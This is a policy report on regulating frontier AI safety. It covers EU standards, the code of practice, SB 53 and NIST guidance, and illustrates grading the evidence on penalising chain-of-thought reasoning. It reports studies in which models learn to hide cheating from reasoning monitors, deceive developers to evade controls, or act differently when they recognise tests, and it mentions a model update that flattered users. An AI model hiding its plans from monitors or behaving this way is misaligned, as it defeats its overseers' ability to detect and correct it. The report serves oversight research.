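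These figures may not conflict. The questionnaire covered the working groups that do the drafting, where the mix may differ, and an "independent" in one count could be a consultant in the other. Outsiders cannot check either count because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that person. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the committee set up to include more people, warns that all current projects are confidential.

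Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and its members' affiliations. The case mattered more than most disputes about standards because, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out, nobody had used harmonised standards to certify respect for fundamental rights before.

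In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told the group that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how the standards bodies produced them. A year later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted that it had to monitor the process and check the results. But it opposed publishing preparatory documents because it said this would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI companies and their expertise.

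That is a good argument against excluding people with conflicts of interest, but a weak one against naming their employers. Medical panels keep some members with conflicts too, but expect them to declare their interests. A list of names and employers would also do little harm to sales of standards.

The European Ombudsman's decision *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (25 November 2026) found no maladministration. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve more civil society groups. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several non-binding suggestions.

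The inquiry took 14 months. In that time, EN 18286 went through public enquiry, adoption and citation, so more openness can now help only with later versions of that standard and the remaining standards.

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Harmonised standards do not yet cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested standards for these models as of October 2026. The EU relies instead on its code of practice.

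Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with comments from about 1,000 participants. They began in September 2024 and published the code on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months later and ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act.

The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and builds on what some companies were already doing. Companies that sign it promise to write a safety framework, assess serious risks before release and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The first company published its framework in September 2023, about 22 months before the practice entered the code.

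The drafters also used research findings. The code's examples of test methods include uplift studies and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault. Companies also have to guard against models that hide their abilities during tests. The code's examples of emerging safeguards include ways to make the chain of thought transparent. The code came out only about four months after OpenAI's researchers published their experiments on penalising a model's reasoning.

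The code requires companies to run tests that are at least state of the art, but they can choose methods from its examples or use something else. It is more exact about administration. For instance, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health.

Companies that sign the code must review their own frameworks at least once a year. Under the AI Act, the AI Office encourages revisions of the code when appropriate, with no fixed timetable. Regulation 2026/1744 requires the Commission to monitor whether the code is achieving its aims and publish an assessment of whether it is adequate.

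A company can use the code to show that it complies with the law, but doesn't get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but the law still applies to them.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires companies to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. The bill was introduced in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, exactly a year after he vetoed a stricter one. The signing came two years after a company first published such a framework, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

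The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they identify catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect their models from theft. They must also report on each new model by the time they release it, much as companies already did in system cards.

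SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds. Each developer's framework must explain how it takes account of national and international standards and accepted good practice, so its content can change without a new law. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, whereas following a voluntary framework had been left to the company.

However, the law does little to stop a company from weakening its framework. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders will at least learn about a weakened promise, which they could have missed before.

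The definition of an incident draws on research on deceptive models. A developer must tell the state if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. The deadline is usually 15 days, but 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

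Only legislators can change the law's main terms. From 2027, a state department will advise them every year on whether definitions such as the computing threshold need updating. That threshold is easy to check, but a dangerous model could fall below it if developers find ways to train one with less computation.

### NIST guidance

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, gives organisations of all kinds a general process for identifying, measuring and managing risks. It predates the company safety frameworks and contains little detail on particular tests.

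In July 2024, nine months after a presidential order called for it, NIST published a generative AI supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework. The supplement covers 12 risks, including invented facts and help with weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. It draws on established practices such as red-teaming and incident reporting. It is more specific than the original framework, but organisations can still choose which actions to take.

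More recent drafts are narrower. One, which reached its second version in January 2025, covers misuse of powerful models. Another, from January 2026, gives advice on choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Shared reporting rules would make results easier to compare, which could help with the problem researchers found when they tried to pool AI safety studies.

NIST can revise its guidance without a vote by legislators or a committee of national bodies. It has promised a formal review of its main AI framework by 2028, which is slow for AI, although it can publish supplements sooner. It is also open to political direction. In July 2025, for reasons other than new research, the White House called for a revision that would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

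| Route | Time to write | What it took up | Who can revise it, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Nearly 3 years 5 months, from request to legal effect | Quality management | CEN and CENELEC; no fixed date for the next version |
| EU code of practice | Just over 9 months, from first meeting to publication | Company frameworks, uplift studies, model organisms | Drafters and signatories, with the AI Office's support; no fixed timetable |
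| SB 53 | Less than 9 months, from bill to signature | Company frameworks, system cards, research on deception | Legislature; yearly advice from 2027 |
| NIST's generative AI supplement | 9 months, from order to publication | Red-teaming, incident reporting | NIST, at any time |

These times have different starting and end points, so they can be compared only roughly. The faster routes also started from existing practices. Companies had been publishing safety frameworks for a year before work on the code began, while JTC 21 had to write detailed requirements for many industries.

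### Fixed techniques and the state of the art

A rule can name the technique that companies must use, or require them to use the best methods currently available. The first kind is easier to follow and enforce, because every company knows what it has to do and an inspector can check whether it has, for example, installed a certain filter.

But a fixed rule can force companies to keep using a poor method. Suppose a regulator in early 2025 had told developers to penalise any reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. The rule would have seemed sensible, but within months OpenAI found in experiments that such penalties could teach models to hide their plans. A rule requiring Anthropic's original constitutional classifiers would have done less damage, but companies would have had to keep running them even after there was a version that needed much less compute.

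How long a rule stays up to date depends on how quickly methods change and how long the rule takes to come into effect. EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its public enquiry to legal effect. If a technique enters a standard at the start of such an enquiry and a better one replaces it a year later, the standard will be up to date for 16 days after taking effect. If the process took three months, the standard would be up to date for about nine months.

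Methods for auditing models can change between a standard's enquiry and the date it gains legal effect. If a standard on model audits had opened for enquiry on the same day as EN 18286, it could not have included Anthropic's tools for turning activations into text. Anthropic used such a tool in a release audit and published the method before that standard would have gained legal effect.

Deadlines for reporting incidents, duties to keep records and requirements to publish a framework should remain useful even when the best safety techniques change. The same applies to quality management, so EN 18286 may remain useful despite the years it took to write. The slow European process is much less suitable for instructions on how to test or train a model.

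A rule that requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods does not lock in one technique, but someone has to decide which methods are state of the art. A company will tend to argue that its own method qualifies. To refute this, a regulator would have to show that a better method existed at the time, that it worked and that the company could reasonably have used it. The evidence may be held by other companies, because some use methods before they publish them.

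Such a rule can also lead people to mistake popularity for evidence. In March 2020 a doctor could have pointed to thousands of colleagues who were prescribing hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. An untested safeguard could likewise become the accepted state of the art if most AI companies adopted it. In addition, few small companies can afford staff to follow the research and work out what the law now requires of them.

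EU regulators already have to make such judgements. Since 2 December 2026, Regulation 2026/1744 has banned AI systems that make sexual images of children or fake intimate images of real people. A general image generator is legal if its provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards, even if someone occasionally gets around them. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

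The preamble lists possible measures, such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its outputs, but does not require any one of them. The second condition is valuable because it requires a provider to show that a filter works on its own system, as well as that competitors use the same one. This is relatively easy to test, since an inspector can try to produce the forbidden images and count how often the safeguards fail. Applying the same test to safeguards against a model that deceives its developer will be much harder.

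## Applying guideline methods to AI safety evidence

Regulators who require state-of-the-art safety methods need someone to judge which methods qualify and how good the evidence is. Guideline panels do this in medicine. AI safety has no such panel, but there is now enough research to try guideline methods on one question, whether developers should avoid rewarding or penalising a model's chain of thought during training.

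The grading below is an illustration made for this report. No panel has approved it, and it is not based on a systematic search, so a panel could reach different ratings.

### The question and the outcomes

"Rewarding or penalising" covers practices that may have different effects. A developer can penalise a model for writing that it plans to cheat, reward it for keeping its reasoning short, or accidentally let the reward system see the reasoning. A developer can also reward reasoning that makes the model's answer easier to predict. A panel would grade each practice separately, because pooling them would be like pooling trials of different drugs.

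For the penalty, the population is language models that reason in writing before they act. The intervention is lowering the reward whenever a monitor finds signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning, and the comparison is training in which the reward does not depend on the reasoning.

The panel also has to define what counts as pressure. Baker and colleagues describe how OpenAI used a monitor to find faulty training tasks, which staff then repaired. Cheating that the monitor missed could still earn a reward, so even these repairs may slightly favour models that hide their plans, though Baker and colleagues had found no evidence of this. Banning every such influence would stop developers from fixing the faulty tasks a monitor finds. The illustration therefore covers only rewards that depend directly on the reasoning.

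The main outcomes are how much cheating a monitor misses, how much the model cheats overall, and harm to people after release. False alarms, usefulness and cost also matter. Suppose the panel decides that a practice does important harm if it makes the monitor miss at least 10 more of every 100 cheats.

### Grading the evidence on penalties

| GRADE step | Judgement | Rating after this step |
|---|---|---|
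| Starting point | Researchers decided which model received the penalty | High |
| Risk of bias | The same automatic check counted cheating with and without the penalty | High |
| Inconsistency | OpenAI's and Google's accidents had different results, probably because the pressure differed in strength | High |
| Indirectness | The main experiment used a less advanced model, simple cheats and a monitor that could not see actions | Moderate |
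| Imprecision | There were very few training runs | Low |
| Selective publication | Companies may have withheld results in either direction | Low, with a warning |

Baker's experiment would start at high. In it, the penalty reduced the share of cheating that the monitor caught from nearly all to almost none. Researchers did not assign the penalty at random, but they can start both training runs from copies of the same model, which makes the runs more closely matched than any two groups of patients. Google's accident is observational evidence and would start at low.

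The check for cheating counted only models that edited the tests, so it would have missed one that wrote the expected answers directly into its code. If the penalised model switched to tricks like that, it cheated more than the check recorded. This possibility weakens the finding that the penalty reduced cheating overall, but not the finding that the model hid the cheating that the check did count.

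The evidence from the two companies' accidents is harder to reconcile. According to the passage Cheng quotes, the share of cheating that Google's model left unmentioned rose by 25 percentage points during one run, well above the threshold of 10. At OpenAI, a general measure of how well a monitor could read the reasoning stayed roughly constant. If the two companies had done the same thing, the panel would have to lower the rating.

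Google's system penalised the reasoning directly, while OpenAI's graders were only shown it, with no measurable effect on their scores. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI also tested various amounts of pressure and found no change in the properties of the reasoning that it examined. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had. Baker and colleagues also found no extra cheating early in training. Weak or brief pressure may therefore do little visible damage, although strong pressure trains models to hide their plans.

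GRADE does not lower a rating for differences that the panel can explain, so the rating for strong, deliberate penalties does not change. The explanation is uncertain, because the companies measured different outcomes and nobody has measured the two kinds of pressure on the same scale. A panel that rejected the explanation would rate the evidence very low. The certainty for accidental exposure, a separate question, is very low either way, because OpenAI's checks could have missed a small effect.

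Indirectness could bias the estimate either way. In real use, a monitor usually has access to the model's actions too, and would catch some cheating that the reasoning doesn't reveal. But frontier training runs may be far larger than the experiments, which would give a model more opportunity to learn to hide its cheating. Redwood considers this the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account.

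The rating drops again for imprecision because tasks within one training run are like patients within one clinic. Even a thousand tasks from one run are weak evidence of how a second run would turn out. If a penalty made no difference, each pair of runs would be equally likely to come out either way, and six pairs would all come out the same way about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶). Researchers have published far fewer than six pairs. The effect in Baker's experiment was so large that luck is an unlikely explanation, so a reader could reasonably choose not to lower the rating for imprecision and call the certainty moderate.

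Selective publication is a concern because companies own most of the evidence. Redwood suggests three ways to read a company's report: assume that undisclosed facts support its conclusion, count only the evidence it shares, or assume that the company chose what to report in order to persuade. OpenAI's investigation looks sound on the first reading and somewhat weaker on the second, and it is not convincing on the third. A panel could use the second reading and state that it did.

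The other outcomes have weaker support. Overall cheating fell in Baker's experiment, but signs of cheating rose during Google's run, and nobody has explained the difference. Certainty about this outcome is therefore very low. There are no studies of harm to people after release.

### Evidence on other kinds of pressure

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) found that models could start to hide what they were doing even without any pressure on their reasoning, so leaving the reasoning alone does not guarantee that it stays readable.

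They also proved a limit on how much the reasoning can help any monitor. Suppose a monitor checks the answer for some property, such as whether the code cheats. Let I be the information, measured in nats, that the reasoning gives about that property beyond what the prompt reveals. Reading the reasoning can then raise the accuracy of the best possible monitor by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the gain is at most 10 percentage points.

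This suggests rewarding reasoning that carries more information about the answer, and giving no reward to reasoning that would fit any answer equally well. The training program samples several chains of thought for the same prompt and calculates how likely each one makes a given answer. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and an average probability of 0.4 across the group. The reward is the logarithm of 0.8/0.4, or about 0.69, before an adjustment for the answer's length.

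*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) used this reward to repair damaged models. The researchers began with a small model they had trained to cheat while evading a monitor. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the repair and 37.4% afterwards. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9% of the solutions that did not cheat. A looser version of the method caught 54.5% of the cheating but raised false alarms to 20.1%.

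Which version is better depends on how common cheating is. If 100 of 10,000 solutions cheat, the stricter version catches 37 of them with 386 false alarms, and the looser one catches about 55 with 1,990. Most companies would probably prefer the stricter version, because someone has to look into the alarms. Yet a measure that multiplies the share of cheating caught by the share of honest solutions not flagged would score the looser version higher, at 0.44 to 0.36. A panel should look at the two shares separately.

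The same paper tested rewards for short reasoning, which make a model cheaper to run. After 200 steps of this training on an open model, the average score for readable and complete reasoning on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the savings. On a mathematics test, it recovered only 24%. These gains are useful, but smaller than the "most or all" reported in the abstract across the paper's experiments. Another AI model scored the reasoning, and one research team produced all the results.

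### Recommendations, conditions and review date

| Practice | Certainty | Illustrative recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising reasoning that reveals misbehaviour | Low | Strong, against, where a developer relies on the reasoning to monitor a frontier model; conditional, against, elsewhere |
| Rewarding short reasoning | Low | Conditional, against, unless the developer measures what monitors lose |
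| Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer | Very low | Use in research only |
| Accidental exposure | Very low | Good practice: test for it before training, and disclose it |

A strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence needs one of GRADE's exceptions, which here would be the one for possible catastrophic harm. No study has measured how much damage a frontier model with hidden plans could do, so the panel would have to acknowledge that it is assuming the damage could be great. Developers would also lose fairly little by forgoing the penalty, because they could still use a monitor to raise alarms or reject solutions, although in Baker's experiment rejecting solutions sometimes left the model with no acceptable one.

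The recommendation should also say when it doesn't apply. Baker and colleagues note that a developer with a reliable independent count of cheating could use the penalty early in training and stop before the model starts to hide its plans. To use this exception, a developer would need to show that its count is reliable on its own tasks.

A sensible review date would be June 2027, about six months away. The panel should meet sooner if someone tests the informative-reasoning reward on a frontier model, or if developers adopt designs that let models do more of their reasoning without words.

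### What a living guideline for AI safety would need

One graded question is manageable, but finding the evidence for dozens would be a huge job. arXiv, where researchers post most AI preprints, received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, the first month it limited each submitter to two papers. That was a record at the time, according to *Times Higher Education*. Most of these papers have nothing to do with AI safety, since arXiv also covers physics, mathematics and other fields. But spending one minute on each abstract would take 703 hours, more than a month of full-time work for four people.

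Software could do the initial sorting, with people checking a sample of what it rejects. It would still miss findings in system cards and company blogs, so the guideline needs a register of findings. Each entry would list the models tested, the number of training runs, the result, who paid for the work and any later replication. Researchers would register important experiments before running them, so that a panel could see which ones were never published. Companies would need a confidential option, because an experiment's title can reveal what they are building.

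Reviewers could pool results more easily if researchers used the same measures. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests for how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the data and the scoring code. Other developers can now run many of the same tests. An independent body should eventually maintain them, because OpenAI also sells models that would be evaluated with them.

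Ties between researchers and companies are a problem for the panel itself. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls for stronger institutions to evaluate AI, and its authors include staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. The panel could follow the medical rule that members with conflicts of interest should be a minority and the chair should have none. Company staff could present evidence and answer questions but leave before the vote. Members would also have to declare shares, grants and free computing time.

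The panel should decide in advance what triggers a revision. Good triggers would be a new study that could change a recommendation, an incident that the guideline should have prevented, a new kind of model, and evidence that companies cannot carry out a rule. An AI panel would have to check several times a year whether models have changed since they were last studied, whereas medical panels seldom need to check this about patients.

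Each rule also needs a test of whether developers follow it. For the rule on penalties, the test could be the automatic check that Redwood Research suggested after Anthropic's repeated errors. Developers should publish the results.

Finally, the guideline needs a route into standards and law. A European standard could require developers to have a written policy on whether rewards may depend on reasoning, and to test that they follow it. The guideline would specify which kinds of reward are acceptable, and the panel could update those details without changing the standard. California's SB 53 already offers another route because it requires developers' frameworks to address accepted good practice, which could include a respected guideline.

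Repeating experiments costs money. Weidinger and colleagues report that running a widely used set of tests once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. If a panel relied on researchers to repeat experiments in their spare time, the work would often not get done because nobody could afford it.

### Trial principles and safety cases

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, offers 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to AI. The guidelines follow five principles. Researchers should measure the ability that matters, show that AI caused any difference they find, state which people and models the result applies to, use sound statistics, and let others check their work.

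Some of the advice deals with problems that drug trials rarely have. People in the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot, and a company may update the model halfway through the study, so researchers should monitor what participants use and keep to one version of the model. For new causal claims, the guidelines also set a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which reduces false positives but requires larger trials.

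These guidelines do not cover experiments on training methods, where researchers compare models rather than people, but much of the advice would still apply. Researchers could decide in advance which outcomes to measure, do several training runs for each method, and report every run. Repeated runs would have helped most with the evidence on penalties.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. A guideline, such as one for heart disease, gives general advice, while a safety case is closer to a doctor's reasons for treating one patient.

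Suppose a developer claims that a monitor would catch its model sabotaging a project. The safety case would break this into smaller claims: the model needs written reasoning to plan the sabotage, training did not teach it to hide that reasoning, and the monitor detects such plans. The guideline would supply general evidence for the second claim. The developer would add its own record of checks showing that the reward system never received the reasoning.

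Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in safety engineering, criticise AI safety cases for focusing on release. Engineers normally start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Similarly, a company that starts its safety case after training can no longer keep the model's reasoning out of the training reward.

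They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork to justify a decision someone has already made. Guideline methods would help a little, because an outside panel would already have judged the general evidence. But the developer would still write the case, and someone independent would need the time and access to challenge it.

### Objections, and how far they can be answered

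A drug trial can stay useful for decades because human bodies change slowly, while an AI experiment may concern a model that nobody uses a year later. GRADE can treat this as indirectness, but if panels lowered every rating for it, developers would learn little from the ratings. It is better to repeat important experiments on several generations of models. Findings should also stay valid longer when their cause is clear. For example, training that gives more reward for hiding plans will push any model toward hiding them, although how fast the model learns to do so may change.

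*Developers hold the data.* A panel can refuse to count evidence it has not seen, which gives companies a reason to share more. Outside review can help too, as Redwood's did with OpenAI's report, but it depends on the company's cooperation. A panel would need confidential access, probably with a regulator's backing, to learn facts a company keeps secret, such as the size of a training run.

*Catastrophes are too rare to provide outcome data.* If 50 releases have caused no catastrophe, the 95% confidence interval for the risk per release still reaches about 6% (roughly 3 divided by the number of releases), which is far too high to be reassuring. Panels therefore have to use warning signs such as hidden cheating. Such signs can be dangerously misleading, as with the heart-rhythm drugs that suppressed irregular beats but increased deaths. A panel can lower the rating of evidence based on indirect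 outcomes, but that doesn't replace the missing data. For the worst risks, panels will probably have to rely more on safety cases than on pooled studies.

More frequent harms are easier to study. Weidinger and colleagues describe how an American reporting system for vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, mainly in boys and young men. Health authorities issued a warning and adjusted dosing advice for that group. AI companies could report emotional harm or dangerous advice in a similar way, and panels could use the reports to revise their recommendations.

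*Models may behave differently when tested.* Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A panel could treat this as a risk of bias that usually runs in one direction, since recognising a test is more likely to suppress misbehaviour than to cause it. A test that finds misbehaviour is then more convincing than one that finds none. But some models may misbehave because an artificial test resembles a game, so researchers should also compare the results with records of real use. Neither step fully solves the problem, and a panel should hesitate to give a high rating to any test result that shows no misbehaviour.

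### Should policy wait for evidence?

The remaining objection is that grading evidence could become an excuse for delay. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make this case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is valuable, but argue that governments that demand too much of it before regulating will systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are new or hard to measure will always have the weakest evidence, and companies control much of what outsiders can learn. They point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence.

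"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that governments should first adopt regulations that help produce evidence about AI risks. It lists 15 goals that would make these risks easier to identify, study and debate. A government can require developers to document their models or report incidents before anyone has proved that the models are dangerous.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defend evidence-based policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They want policymakers to use credible research and analysis and to help produce it. For example, policymakers could encourage tests before release, require more openness from companies, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers. Without some standard of evidence, a government could choose rules because they sound cautious or because someone lobbied for them.

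Both groups want governments to act now to produce evidence, so they agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and Bommasani both helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, which calls the conflict an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. They disagree about what to do when the evidence stays weak. Casper's group worries more about inaction, and Bommasani's puts more weight on having credible grounds for a rule.

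The chain-of-thought example supports part of each position. The penalty looks like a sensible precaution but can backfire, so precautions need evidence too. But a panel that waited for high-certainty evidence would have given no advice about the penalty.

It would be fair to require stronger evidence for rules that are more burdensome or harder to reverse. Low-certainty evidence should be enough to require record-keeping, incident reports or a check on the reward system. A rule that forces every developer to train models in a particular way should need much better evidence, because a mistake would affect all of them at once. Bans may sometimes have to come before strong evidence is available, when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible. In each case, rule-makers can use GRADE to show how weak the evidence is and still act on it.

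### Acting within days: aviation and software security

Other fields can act much faster than guideline panels. On 5 January 2024 a fuselage panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the US aviation regulator, the FAA, grounded about 171 similar planes until mechanics had inspected them. It did this through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part.

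Software companies publish security advisories, which describe a flaw and usually offer a fix. Most customers can ignore them, but governments can require some fixes. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a component of a vast number of programs. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with it. A week later, CISA issued an emergency directive that moved the deadline up by a day and added instructions.

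This speed depends on the kind of evidence. Inspectors don't need a randomised trial to know that a hole in a plane is a fault, and they can look for the same fault in every plane of that type. A guideline panel usually has to estimate an average effect from studies that disagree.

Speed also depends on preparation. The FAA knows who operates each plane, manufacturers must report certain faults, and the law already allows the agency to ground aircraft. The first instruction can be simple, such as to stop flying or disconnect the machine, while engineers look for a permanent solution. Someone can then check whether the operator has complied.

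A fast response can also give false comfort. Nine days after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive. The directive gave airlines three days to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but left the faulty system in place. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Emergency measures therefore need a gradual rollout where possible, a way to reverse them, and a date by which someone checks whether they worked.

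Some AI failures are similar enough to a loose aircraft part to be handled the same way. If one developer finds that a common piece of training software exposes reasoning to the reward system, other users of that software can check for the same fault within hours, without knowing exactly how much harm it causes. An alert could go to every developer on a list, with a deadline for reporting what they found. The living guideline would cover questions that take longer to answer, such as which rewards make reasoning easier to monitor.

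AI already has some of the necessary pieces. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for all users at once, as OpenAI did after an update made its model flatter users. This is easier than recalling planes from hundreds of airlines. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or recall a general-purpose model. California requires developers to report some incidents, but its law doesn't set up a way to order other companies to look for the same fault. For open-weight models, there is no complete list of users to alert, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.
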